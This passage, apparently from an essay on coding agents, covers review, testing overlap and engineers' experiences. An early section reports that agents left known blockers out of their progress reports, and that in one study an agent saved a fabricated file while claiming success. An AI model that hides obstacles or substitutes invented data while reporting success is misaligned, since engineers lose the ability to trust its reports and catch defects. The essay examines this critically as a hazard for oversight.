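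Peer review weakens when an agent writes the code, because the change is harder for the reviewer to understand. A reviewer with a question used to ask the author, who could say what she had tried and why she had rejected it. Now the reviewer asks the engineer who delegated the work, and she may know only what she requested. She can ask the agent, which will give a fluent answer, but it may have inferred that answer from the finished code, so the reviewer has to check the explanation as well as the code.

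Review also used to mean that two people understood a change, its author and its reviewer. When an agent writes the code, nobody understands the change until someone reads it carefully. If a team counts the delegating engineer's own check as the required review, it can follow its review rule with only one person understanding the change.

Agents also produce more code to review. Five agents that each finish one change a day produce 25 a week, while a typical Google developer reviewed four. Dividing the 2.6 hours by those four changes gives roughly 40 minutes each, so reviewing 25 at the same pace would take more than 16 hours a week. This estimate is crude, but it shows why some teams have turned to AI reviewers or dropped human review altogether.

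**Honest progress reporting also weakens**, and there is direct evidence of this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", meaning that the models had come across the problem and left it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception", although a model might mislead the engineer in this way without anything like an intention to deceive.

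*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a worse possibility, in which an agent fails to download a file, saves a made-up one instead and tells the user that all went well. To find out how common this is, the researchers built 200 tasks in which tools were broken or missing, inputs were incomplete, or the agent could do only part of what the user asked. The tasks came from fields such as economics, medicine and law, so the results don't give a rate for software work.

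OpenAI's result doesn't give such a rate either. It compares one model with another in situations designed to produce obstacles. Engineers also leave things out of their reports. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, and the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. The finding matters mainly because so much of the advice on managing agents relies on the agents' own reports. Osmani has agents stop after 15 minutes without significant progress and say what is blocking them, which works only if the agent mentions the missing file. An engineer can have a separate server run the tests instead of taking the agent's word that they passed, but the server won't detect that the agent quietly replaced a missing list of exchange rates with invented ones unless someone wrote a test for it.

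**Reputation no longer works in its usual way**, because an agent loses nothing when its work turns out badly. The engineer can still track how a model performs, and because thousands of other people use the same model, she may have more evidence about it than a manager has about a new employee. But this record is less useful for deciding what to check. A developer who has handled payments well for three years will probably handle the next payment change well, whereas Eini finds that agents are ignorant in ways that surprise him. The record also goes out of date when a new model comes out. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in the workplace tasks but reported obstacles less reliably, so an engineer who had learned when to trust the old model's reports would have had to learn again.

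**An agent also doesn't grow over time from a reviewer's corrections.** At Google, a reviewer who explained something to a new colleague could hope not to have to explain it again. An agent applies a correction to the current change, but next week it starts without that correction unless somebody has added it to the instructions. The engineer who made the correction is the one most likely to learn from it. Better models arrive, often faster than a junior engineer improves, but the reviewer's comments on the spending limit didn't cause the improvement, and a new model may still make the same mistake.

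Defenders of the comparison can point out that the safeguards used with human engineers cause problems that don't arise with agents. Google's developers described reviews in which an author took the tone of a comment badly, or a reviewer withheld approval to make a colleague change their behaviour. An engineer can reject an agent's work four times in a row without hurting anyone. She can also ask for two designs and throw one away, which would waste a colleague's time and be rather unkind if she did it every day. Critics can accept all of this and reply that it makes the engineer's job more pleasant but doesn't help her find which of the agent's changes are wrong.

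### When two checks miss the same mistakes

Teams often respond to a weak safeguard by adding another. How much this helps depends on whether the second check finds mistakes that the first one misses.

Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 defects. Tests catch 60 percent of them and review catches 50 percent. If the two miss defects independently, the tests leave 40 and review catches half of those, so 20 escape. If review catches only defects that the tests catch too, all 40 escape, and the hours that people spent on review have prevented nothing. In general,

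share that escapes = 1 − *t* − *r* + *b*

where *t* is the share that tests catch, *r* is the share that review catches and *b* is the share that both catch. Adding *b* corrects for counting those defects twice. With independent checks, *b* is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which gives 0.2. With complete overlap, *b* is 0.5, which gives 0.4. The overlap could also be as small as 0.1, in which case nothing would escape. A reviewer who deliberately looks for what tests tend to miss can therefore do better than an independent one.

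A team may not be able to tell which situation it is in. Reviewers normally see a change after it has passed the tests. If they can catch only what the tests catch, they will find nothing wrong, just as they would if the code had no faults.

The overlap also affects which check to add next. Suppose 40 defects get past the existing checks and the team can add one reviewer. A reviewer that catches 50 percent of all defects, but only ones the existing checks already catch, still leaves 40. A reviewer that catches only 30 percent, independently of the other checks, leaves 28. The second is the better choice, even though it would find fewer defects if tested alone.

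Osmani and Anthropic both suggest having one agent write the change and another review it. The second agent starts afresh, so it won't share a mistaken assumption that the first one made halfway through the task. But if both run on the same model, they share the same training and may fill a gap in the request in the same way. For example, if the first agent uses the server's clock for the spending limit, the second may accept that choice. A model from another company might be more independent. Osmani gives no figures for how often the two agents miss the same defects. A plausible guess is that a second agent catches slips in the code nearly as well as an independent check would, but is much less reliable at catching misunderstandings of what the customer or the company wanted.

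Human reviewers aren't fully independent of the tests either. The defects that Bacchelli and Bird found in review comments were mostly small logic errors, including unusual cases that good tests would also catch. Some evidence suggests that reviewers also overlap with one another. A study of several companies and open-source projects by Rigby and Bird, cited by Sadowski and colleagues, found that reviews attracted few extra comments once they had more than two active reviewers. At Google, by contrast, reviews with more reviewers had more comments. The number of comments is a poor measure of defects found, so neither result settles how much a second or third reviewer adds.

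A colleague can still bring knowledge that the author lacks. The one who asked whether a subscription renewal counts towards the limit raised a case that the request, the code and the tests had all left out. Another copy of the agent could ask that question too, and newer models probably ask it more often than older ones did. But if someone who has dealt with angry subscribers reads the change, the team doesn't have to rely on the model to consider how it affects subscribers.

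### What engineers gave up when they became managers

Even if every safeguard worked, the engineer might miss writing code. Eini missed it when his team grew. He had wanted more people so that he wouldn't have to do everything himself, but he hadn't expected the change to bother him so much. He kept thinking that he could finish a feature by the end of the week if he could only sit down and write it. He makes a similar trade with Claude, but says he is "loving it". He wonders whether other developers find the trade hard because they have never managed anyone.

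Perhaps, then, more people are now losing flow as newly promoted managers long have, and they will get used to it as Eini did. Tech leads, the senior engineers who guide a team's technical work, may have to adjust the least, since many already spent their days reviewing other people's code and wrote their own in between. But Eini is one founder looking back on a difficult period that ended well. People who became managers, hated it and left the industry don't write that kind of essay, and Eini gave up coding on unusually favorable terms.

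Many managers choose their job by applying for it or at least accepting an offer, although some do so only because their company has no other route to a higher salary. An engineer whose employer adopts agents may keep the same title while the work changes, without having chosen the change. This difference hardly exists for engineers who take up agents eagerly and without pressure.

Promotion to manager also tends to bring more money and higher status. Supervising five agents does not automatically bring either, particularly when everyone else on the team does it too. An engineer who delivers three times as much might eventually earn more, but that depends on how many other engineers can do the same and on who keeps the gain. Neither Eini nor Osmani discusses this.

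The difference in human contact can make supervising agents either less or more appealing than managing engineers. A manager who no longer spends afternoons absorbed in code may enjoy watching a nervous beginner become someone the team relies on. Eini's comparison between agents and junior developers fits the reviewing well, but it leaves out this reward, since Claude doesn't go on to lead a team. But many engineers turned down management because it involved appraisals, quarrels and dismissals, and agents let them delegate without any of these. They also stay closer to the technical decisions than many managers do, and they see the result while they still remember what they asked for.

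The comparison is hardest to judge when it comes to returning to coding. A manager who regrets the move can ask for an engineering job again, though with rusty skills, some loss of pride and possibly lower pay. Returning looks much easier for an engineer with agents, who can close the terminal this afternoon and write the spending limit herself. But if her colleagues and competitors all work at the speed of agents, she may not be able to keep up without them. That pressure kept Danjou at seven terminals after his flow had gone. The manager could go back because companies still needed most of their technical staff to write code. When only one person in eight became a manager, the other seven could keep their long afternoons of coding, and someone who loved that part of the work could turn the promotion down.

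## What engineers say they have lost and gained

Engineers who write about coding agents often say they are grieving, but they miss different things. One misses being absorbed for hours. Another concentrates as well as ever but no longer feels that the finished program is hers. An engineer who delegates the spending limit might have either experience, both or neither, and what would help her depends on which she has. Some engineers say they enjoy their work more than they have for years.

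### Concentration and pride in difficult work

Orosz, a former engineer at Uber and Microsoft, writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, he accepts that AI will probably write most of the code he ships, because AI is faster and the results are similar. Some of his best memories of building software are of holding several ideas in his head while he typed them out, then running the program and seeing it work.

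He also wonders whether he will still get the same satisfaction from the fact that complicated code is hard to write. He remembers how daunting his first university coding class was and how lost he felt in the codebase at his first job. After years of practice he had a valuable skill, and he could prove it by writing code that worked. This kind of pride doesn't depend on being absorbed in the work. An engineer might not feel it after an afternoon absorbed in an easy task, but might feel it after a week of irritating, constantly interrupted work on a bug nobody else could fix.

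Orosz describes a love-hate relationship with coding, because complex code took so much focus and estimates of how long it would take caused so many conflicts. He ends by asking whether engineers will now get into the zone by thinking about higher-level problems rather than by coding. Danjou predicted much the same but later withdrew the prediction.

Danjou misses having a whole system in his head, including the data, the unusual cases and how the parts interact. In that state he caught bugs before writing them. Directing seven agents feels to him more like air traffic control. Beck, a programmer who pioneered writing tests before code, describes a similar change in *Return of Multi-tasking?* (2025). He had spent much of his career giving people permission to work on one thing at a time, but as he brings agents into his work, he is doing something that looks more and more like multi-tasking.

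Danjou still takes pride in a good architectural decision, or in noticing when Claude starts taking the wrong approach, and he likes shipping in a day what used to take a week. But he is gradually losing the pleasure of turning a hard problem over in his mind until he sees the shape of the solution.

### Authorship and control of detail

Some engineers mourn the loss of making software themselves. *Grief and the AI Split* (Orchard, 2026) quotes an essay by Nolan Lawson, who expects to miss molding code like clay, wrestling with a bug until two in the morning, and being able to point to a project on GitHub and say "I made this".

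Danjou, by contrast, still felt that he had built what his agents produced, though he hadn't typed a line of code by hand for months. *Stack Underflow* (Malouf, 2026) is much bleaker. Malouf, an engineer at a large technology company, describes much of his work as that of "a stenographer and a puppet". He often pastes material into an agent and lets it do "all the thinking and execution". He then puts its answers into his own words and makes its documents more readable.

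The difference may lie in who makes the decisions. Danjou still chooses the architecture and redirects the agents, while Malouf sometimes lets agents make the decisions as well as write the code. An engineer who decides what counts as a day for a spending limit, and where the code should check it, might therefore feel that the feature is hers even though she typed none of it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, 2025) reports that experienced developers enjoyed working with agents while keeping control of the design, which is consistent with this explanation. But showing that control explains the difference would require comparing engineers who delegate different amounts.

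Malouf also worries about his own coding skills. He took a coding test, half for fun, and found that he could have taught the solution but couldn't write it. After more than ten years as a programmer, he gave up. One abandoned test is weak evidence of how much skill engineers in general are losing, but it explains why he feels insecure as a manager of agents. An engineering manager whose coding has gone rusty can ask a team of people who code every day, but Malouf thinks his colleagues are all, to some extent, handing off their work to agents too.

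Losing control of detail can also affect customers, as Danjou found at Mergify. The company sells a merge queue, a tool that manages the order in which changes join the shared code. Danjou had Copilot build a feature for it called autoqueue. He reviewed the code every day, and his team reviewed it too, but everyone missed that autoqueue assumed another part of the system, workflow automation, would always be switched on. Customers who used autoqueue without workflow automation ran into the bug.

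Danjou blames the bug on nobody knowing the system well enough to see the assumption, which didn't show in the changed lines. He was running one agent then and now runs seven. He may be right, but engineers made assumptions like this when they wrote every line themselves, and one bug isn't enough evidence that they now make more of them. He also blames the system, whose parts had hidden dependencies on one another. He says agents keep having trouble with these, which has led him to use smaller modules with cleaner boundaries, and he counts that as an unexpected benefit.

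Reading the agent's code more carefully may not give an engineer the detail back. One engineer described trying this in a comment on Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*. The commenter had recently returned to engineering from managing engineers, felt rusty, and decided to let agents write everything. Claude Fable fixed a nasty bug in an unfamiliar part of the project almost at once. The commenter spent several days checking the fix, asked for a few adjustments, and sent it to colleagues, whose strict review it passed easily. A week later, the commenter could barely explain the fix to their manager, and decided to return to coding by hand.

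The comment is anonymous and concerns one bug. The commenter had examined the change well enough to approve it but had not learned it well enough to explain it. A team that relies on the person who delegated a change to answer questions about it may not get answers, even when that person reviewed it carefully.

Newport, a computer scientist who writes about concentration at work, tells a similar story about a senior engineer in Silicon Valley. In January the engineer wrote to him that Claude Code had changed his job overnight and cut a week's task to about two days. Some months later he wrote that features he had generated had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had told him he would be fired if it happened again. He now writes most of his code himself and uses AI for narrow tasks such as tests and throwaway scripts. He admits that it was easy to skip careful review while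 everyone was trying to work ten times faster, so haste may have contributed to the crashes as much as the agent did.

### Talking to colleagues

Malouf also uses agents in conversation. When another engineer messages him a technical question beyond his knowledge, he pastes the exchange into the agent. In meetings he sometimes types a question into it while the speaker is still asking, so that he can answer without a pause. His colleagues get an answer, probably a reasonable one, but don't find out that he doesn't know it himself. If someone asked him why the spending limit sits on the server, they might both come away understanding no more about each other's work.

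Beck thinks that the "natural" use of agents, which he calls genies, will isolate programmers further. In *Can Genies Break Down Silos?* (2026), he says programmers already suffer from isolation, "even if they enjoy it", and objects to the excitement about teams of one.

Beck's closing words explain why this loss is hard to weigh. Some programmers like working alone, and an agent spares both them and a busy colleague the awkwardness of a basic question. Larson, chief technology officer at Imprint, values this highly. Before he used agents, he could get honest answers to large questions from strong engineers, but for small questions he had to take up an engineer's time or decide without knowing enough. In *Coding at work (after a decade away)*, he lists answering questions about the codebase first among the things the new tools do well.

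### Engineers who prefer the new work

Larson had hardly written software at work for ten years. He wanted to, but he lacked long enough blocks of time, and an hour of coding always seemed less valuable to the company than an hour of hiring or planning. In a little over six months at Imprint, where he leads about 50 engineers, he merged 104 pull requests, more than in the previous decade. Between meetings he checks one of several Claude Code sessions, reviews what it has done and suggests the next step. He spends another hour or two a week on harder thinking.

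Danjou's day is now split into stretches of a few minutes. Larson's day was already split up, and agents let him use the short stretches. They may be doing very similar work, but Danjou compares it with an afternoon of uninterrupted concentration, while Larson compares it with another meeting.

The same difference in starting point helps explain why Larson and the former manager who couldn't explain the bug fix disagree about whether supervising agents helps them understand the code. Larson says he has slowly built a mental model of Imprint's code. When he led managers, his model was never more than superficial, so whatever he learns from directing agents is an improvement. The former manager wanted the knowledge an engineer gets from writing the fix, and didn't get it from a few days of review.

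Larson acknowledges that many of the 104 changes were small edits to settings or documentation, and that none was the hardest task available. He also knows that a senior person can easily write software that feels helpful but leaves the team busier. He avoids urgent work unless he can finish it the same day, watches his own releases, and fixes the bugs he causes. He usually accepts reviewers' suggestions even when he has no strong view, because it is hard for an engineer to criticize the chief technology officer's code. If he can't find time for all this, he believes he is stealing time from the team. His account shows that agents can let a manager enjoy coding again, but only his engineers can say whether they are glad to review four extra changes a week.

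Some engineers who had not been away from coding also report gains. Russo, who leads engineers at the video software company HeyGen, writes in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (2026) that he hasn't written the main code of a change by hand for at least a year. He usually first sees the code in a pull request, where he still reads it and checks that it works. He finds it hard to believe how much more he ships than before, while also leading a team.

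Beck's gains are more ambiguous. He told the journalist Clive Thompson that AI had got him going again and that he was finishing more projects than ever, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?* He also called the unpredictability of the results "addictive, in a slot-machine way". That could be a warning as much as a compliment, since people can lose track of time at a slot machine as they can in flow.

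Several of Newport's commenters are having fun. Since the start of the year, one has built products that run well and in a few cases earn money. They argue with the AI about architecture, have a second AI review the first one's work, and don't understand why other people are bored. Another had designed software for developers to build but had never coded, and now has "the timer app of my dreams". Both work on new projects, with no old code for an agent to misinterpret.

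A third commenter had written to Newport about how much they loved using Claude Code on a project of their own. They then used it on their employer's large, messy software for reinsurance contracts and were embarrassed. They had to redo most of the tasks, and the biggest change worked for the case at hand but broke all the others. An engineer's enthusiasm may therefore depend at least as much on the codebase as on what the engineer values.

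### Whose accounts these are

Danjou feels pride without flow, and a single honest account is enough to show that this can happen. Researchers can also use accounts this detailed to decide which losses to ask about separately.

Essays can't show how many engineers feel the same way. Russo doesn't know anyone who still codes by hand, while one of Newport's commenters writes all their code that way, and each could easily think their circle was typical. People who write essays have usually reached a strong opinion, and those who noticed little difference have less to publish. Newport informally surveyed more than 300 developers during the winter, and most described moving from writing code to instructing agents. At least one commenter took part by writing to him, and his readers probably include an unusual number of people who care about concentration.

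Commercial interests can favor either praise or criticism of AI coding. Summers (2026) writes from Pydantic, a company that sells tools for building and monitoring AI agents, and in *The Human-in-the-Loop is Tired* calls programming with AI "genuinely useful and genuinely destabilizing". The admission of trouble is therefore more persuasive than praise would be.

The writers also come from a narrow part of the profession, and most have at least ten years' experience. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) finds that the developers who benefit from AI tend to be senior and from the Global North. A junior contract developer in Bangalore might have more to lose and less freedom to say so in public.

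Another difficulty is that these accounts rely on memory. Csikszentmihalyi's subjects rated their state of mind when the pager went off, but these writers compare this week's work with work they did years ago. They may remember working on a bug until two in the morning as more enjoyable than it was.

### What the interview studies add

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish company with 1,200 employees that makes software for health services, tax authorities and other heavily regulated customers. The company had begun promoting AI tools about a year earlier. It dropped GitHub Copilot after three months because of complaints about quality and replaced it with Claude Code and Claude Desktop. Staff didn't have to use the tools, but managers encouraged them to move up a five-level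 scale whose top level was work done mainly by agents.

The interviews averaged about 50 minutes. The researchers labelled passages in words close to the speakers' own, grouped the labels into patterns, and looked for connections between the patterns. Twelve of the participants later read a 15-page report and discussed it with the researchers. These participants generally recognized their experience in the report, and the researchers did not change their interpretation.

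Alami and colleagues identify five losses. One, which they call "craft identity disruption", occurs when AI takes over the activities that people had defined themselves by professionally. One lead engineer told them that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was", and that he now prompts an AI and reads what it writes. The researchers treat the loss of enjoyment and meaning as separate. Another engineer had been proud of knowing his keyboard shortcuts and moving quickly around the code, and found that these skills no longer mattered much. This is a smaller loss than Orosz's or Lawson's, and people who don't program might never think to ask about it.

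The researchers also counted how many people in each role had mentioned each cost:

| Cost | Engineers | Architects | Testers | Senior managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted craft identity | 10 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Less meaning and satisfaction | 10 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Anxiety about answering for AI's work | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| More mental effort | 7 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
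| Distress about an uncertain future | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |

Alami and colleagues suggest that people lose most when AI replaces the work in which they used their expertise. That would explain why engineers mention nearly all the losses, while one tester, who uses AI to find gaps in her tests, really likes working with it. Software architects, who design a system's overall structure, can now try out ideas without needing a developer to build a prototype. One said that he "suddenly had a developer in my back pocket". But the developer then loses a chance to object, and one engineer remarked that architects no longer have "a developer saying no to them".

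A single relevant remark in an interview was enough to count, so the ten out of ten doesn't mean that all ten engineers were unhappy. The study looked for costs, which it defined as adverse experiences, and asked about concerns, so it had no comparable count of gains. Participants were volunteers, which could have attracted people with complaints. The director of the AI programme recruited them, knew who they were and gave an interview herself, which could have made critics cautious. Nineteen of the 21 participants had worked in software for at least ten years.

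Alami and colleagues' paper also has small inconsistencies. It attributes nearly the same sentence, about the final product no longer feeling like something the speaker made, to two different engineers. It illustrates craft identity disruption with a senior programme manager's remark, "I did not go to university to do this", yet counts no senior managers as having experienced it. He may have been describing other people's feelings, which the researchers excluded from the count. These problems make the paper's numbers less reliable than its descriptions.

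The engineers also described how they responded to their losses. The lead engineer quoted above starts each day by coding by hand. Another reserves part of his coding time to do the same, and the one junior engineer in the sample limits how much he delegates. Such habits might protect a skill, but the researchers found that identity was harder to protect this way. Some participants decided that their job was to deliver software, not code, and others put up with the change. The lead engineer answered, "I don't. I just keep going," when the interviewer asked how he dealt with the extra mental burden.

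Engineers may lose status. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) describes an informal ranking in software companies, in which testers often come below developers. It cites a survey of 220 professionals in four countries, in which a major disadvantage of a testing career was being seen as "a second-class citizen". If agents write the code and developers check it, developers move towards work that many of them used to look down on. Melegati proposes interviews to find out whether developers and testers adjust differently, so the loss of status is expected but not yet shown.

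Engineers' concerns also seem to depend on their experience. Melegati summarizes a 2024 study in which Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn interviewed 11 engineers at one large organization. Junior engineers felt that AI threatened their ownership of the work and their freedom to act, while senior engineers worried about their responsibility for the code and control over it. With the tools of 2024, those engineers still wrote far more of the code themselves than engineers who use agents do.

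*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers. They felt more independent on tasks they had already mastered, but doubted how much of that independence was their own. They agreed that developers in general depend too much on AI, but denied that they did so themselves. At least some of them were probably wrong in that denial. People can reliably report feelings such as pride or boredom, but they are poor judges of their own dependence.

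### Building and coding

Orchard thinks the disagreement comes from a difference between two kinds of developer. Before agents, those who loved the craft and those who wanted to "make it go" did identical work, so nobody could see their different motives. Orchard belongs to the second group. At seven he learned to program a Commodore 64 because he wanted to make things happen on the screen, and he moved to a harder language only because the first was too slow. He had feared that agents would end the puzzle-solving, but found that it had moved to architecture and to directing the AI. He is still as pleased as ever when something he thought up finally runs. He does grieve for the open web and for a career in web development that feels less secure, but not for typing code.

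An engineer who mainly wants customers to have a working spending limit has less to lose than one who enjoys finding a neat way to make the second payment wait, but many people don't fit either group. The architect who was delighted with the developer in his back pocket also told Alami and colleagues that AI was "taking away all the fun parts" and had made him a "prompt monkey". The reinsurance programmer moved from one group to the other when the codebase changed. The lead engineer who had defined himself by writing code said he always thought producing it was the real work, because code was what the customer wanted and used, so he saw himself as coding in order to build.

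Hong (2026), in *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft*, accepts Orchard's distinction but blames market pressure. Craft-lovers can still write code by hand, but the market penalizes them for being slower. Hong maintains open-source software on grants, with no employer comparing developers' output. In that setting, Hong writes the interesting code by hand, gives the model repetitive code and test scaffolding, and doesn't feel Lawson's grief. The Danish interviews offer some support. The company didn't require anyone to use AI, but a test manager who disliked having her progress measured was sure that people were also "motivated to use AI by fear".

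If Hong is right, an employer could prevent much of the loss by letting engineers choose which work to delegate. They could again spend an afternoon absorbed in their work and feel that they had made something. This would help Orosz less, because his pride came partly from having a rare skill that was hard to acquire. He can still write difficult code by hand, but the skill is no longer rare. Hong also concedes that the difference in speed would remain under any economic system, and that every community would have to decide what to do about its slower members.

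Others conclude that coding and building were always separate jobs. Cooper, in *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming*, assigns coding to the agent and programming to the engineer. On Beck's podcast *Still Burning*, Jessica Kerr argues that AI has split the programmer's job in two. She compares handmade code to handmade furniture after IKEA, and says programmers still have to understand what to build, prove that it works, and look after the people, code and agents that learn from one another.

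This division is easiest to accept for someone who has already done both jobs. Orchard was afraid that he would lose the ability to tell whether code was right, but found that after decades of reading and reviewing code, he could still do it. Danjou doubts that developers who start their careers with agents will acquire that ability. He argues that if they have never held a whole system in their heads, they won't know which questions to ask. If he is right, even a developer who cares only about making things work may need to spend some years writing code.

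## What surveys find about flow, focus and control

Essays and interviews show that engineers can lose flow when they work with AI, but not how common this is. Two groups of researchers have surveyed larger numbers of programmers, and their results seem to conflict. In one survey, professionals thought, on average, that AI had slightly improved their flow. In the other, programmers reported far less deep focus with AI than without it.

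### Six months with coding assistants

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and invited them back in April 2025. The first survey received 158 eligible responses and the second 101, with 95 people answering both. Respondents lived in 28 countries, although 41 percent of the first group were in New Zealand. In the first survey, 70 percent used GitHub Copilot and 70 percent used ChatGPT, so most were accepting suggestions or asking questions, and few could have been waiting for an agent to finish a long task.

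The engineers said whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when they used AI. By April 2025, 82 percent said they spent less time writing code and 2 percent said they spent more. Reviewing code was the only task that they rated, on average, as taking more time, and the increase was slight, at 3.15 on a scale where 3 means no difference.

Vella and Blincoe also examined whether the balance of the work was changing. They grouped designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. Then they subtracted each person's average rating for creation from their average for verification. Among the 88 people they could compare, the mean difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53, a statistically significant change (chance alone would rarely produce one so large).

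None of the six tasks changed significantly by itself, however, and in April 2025 the engineers still thought they spent less time testing with AI than without it, though the saving had shrunk. They may also have done some checking that the six labels didn't cover. An engineer who glances at a suggested line and rejects it has evaluated the AI's work, but may not think of this as reviewing code. This possibility is one reason Vella and Blincoe proposed supervisory engineering work as a separate category.

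Vella and Blincoe asked engineers how using AI affected three aspects of their experience of the work, on a scale from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"). They defined flow as working seamlessly and concentrating without interruptions. The table covers the 94 people who answered these questions both times.

| Effect of AI on | October 2024 | April 2025 | Rated it higher the second time | Rated it lower |
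|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops (how quickly and effectively they get and use feedback) | 3.73 | 3.95 | 33% | 18% |
| Cognitive load (the mental effort the work takes) | 3.74 | 3.60 | 19% | 29% |
| Flow | 3.54 | 3.36 | 27% | 35% |

Only the improvement in feedback was statistically significant. The fall in the average flow rating from 3.54 to 3.36 may be chance, or a decline too small for a survey of 94 people to detect. Both averages are above 3, so on average these engineers thought AI helped their flow a little. Vella and Blincoe write of "eroding" developer experience, which is stronger than these averages support.

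The evidence of a problem is stronger among the engineers who were unhappy. The share who rated at least one of the three aspects as worse with AI rose from 14 percent in October 2024 to 27 percent in April 2025. Flow was the most common complaint, affecting 54 percent of the unhappy group in October and 76 percent in April. These percentages imply that the number who thought AI harmed their flow rose from about seven of the 94 engineers to about 19, or one in five. Opinions about flow had spread further apart, but the average barely moved because other engineers' ratings went up. An employer who looked only at the average would have missed the growing number of complaints. Vella and Blincoe give no significance test for the rise from 14 to 27 percent, and the rise depends on where they drew the line between "worse" and "about the same".

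Meanwhile, 84 percent of respondents said both times that AI had made them more productive. Vella and Blincoe call this combination a "productivity-experience paradox". One engineer told them that AI "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process". The combination is less paradoxical if flow and a sense of progress are separate experiences, as Starr and colleagues' interviews suggest.

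In October, engineers who thought AI helped their flow also tended to think it helped their productivity, with a correlation of 0.49 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). By April the correlation had fallen to 0.20. Engineers whose flow rating fell weren't detectably more likely to lower their productivity rating, but this isn't very informative because 77 percent gave the same productivity rating both times. Vella and Blincoe also deliberately left "productivity" undefined, so engineers may have meant different things by it, such as finishing more features or doing less tedious typing.

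### The same programmers with and without AI

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) reports a survey run between June and September 2026, when coding agents were in wide use. It analyses responses from 48 people: 33 software engineers, nine students, and six researchers or educators. Each person rated their agreement with 26 statements, such as "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed". They rated each statement from 1 to 5 twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

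| Statement, shortened | Without AI | With AI | People rating it lower with AI | Same | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enter deep focus | 4.25 | 3.02 | 26 | 18 | 4 |
| I control the design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| I talk through technical problems with peers | 4.00 | 3.06 | 26 | 19 | 3 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 | 5 | 16 | 27 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 | 5 | 25 | 18 |
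| I write large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| I refactor existing code | 3.92 | 4.04 | 11 | 20 | 17 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 | 14 | 23 | 11 |

The differences in the first five rows are statistically significant, but those in the last three are not. The difference for deep focus is large, with 26 people associating it less with AI programming and only four associating it more. The survey's statement about deep focus describes absorption, including not noticing time pass, but not the enjoyment that is also part of flow.

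Mali and colleagues suggest that engineers lose focus because they turn to something else while an AI tool finishes a task, which can take seconds, minutes or hours, and then have to come back. The increase in task switching fits this explanation, but it was one of the smaller differences and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the people they had excluded from the main analysis.

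The ratings for control and for losing track of code match Danjou's account of Mergify, where nobody knew the system well enough to notice a hidden assumption. People can also lose control of a design without noticing at first, as the engineer would if the agent chose the server's clock for the spending limit.

It's less clear whether fewer conversations with peers are a loss. The survey's largest difference was in searching documentation and forums, which fell from 4.19 to 2.46. People probably now ask the AI many of the questions they used to look up or take to a colleague. Some of those conversations with colleagues would have taught both people something, while others would have interrupted someone over a forgotten command. The survey doesn't separate the two kinds.

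The survey results on writing code seem to conflict. In Vella and Blincoe's survey, 82 percent of engineers spent less time writing code with AI, but Mali and colleagues' respondents agreed about equally on average, with and without AI, that they write large blocks of original code from scratch. Individually, 16 people gave a lower rating with AI and 20 gave a higher one. Some of the 20 may have counted code the AI wrote on their instructions as their own. Mali and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have rated how often they do something, how well the statement applies, or what they prefer.

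They also tested whether the items without a significant difference were really unchanged, counting any gap smaller than half a point as no change. Finding and fixing bugs met this standard, and solving hard problems independently barely did. Refactoring and writing unit tests (automated tests of small pieces of code) narrowly missed it. The result for writing code from scratch was inconclusive, so the survey doesn't show that engineers write as much code as ever.

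### Larger differences among experienced programmers

Mali and colleagues compared 34 people who had programmed for at least five years with 14 who had programmed for less. Averaged over all 26 statements, with the scores for unpleasant experiences reversed, the experienced group rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower than programming without it, and the less experienced group rated it 0.10 points lower. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers looked at software engineers alone.

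Experienced programmers probably had more to lose. They had spent years learning to hold a system in their heads, and they remember working that way. In the less experienced group, 12 of the 14 had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little to compare it with.

Experienced programmers may also use AI differently. JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports the company's survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. About a quarter of senior developers had agents generate more than 80 percent of their code. A smaller share of juniors did, and juniors were more likely to write code themselves with some AI help. If the same was true of Mali and colleagues' respondents, the experienced group may have been describing days spent supervising agents, and the others days spent programming with an assistant.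 Nobody can check this, because Mali and colleagues didn't ask which tools people used.

The experienced group might also have idealised the past, as some of the essayists may have done. About half of the difference between the groups came from the experienced group's higher ratings for programming without AI. The comparison is exploratory, since Mali and colleagues chose the five-year dividing line after collecting the responses. The groups did not differ significantly on any single statement after the researchers corrected for the number of statements tested.

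### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

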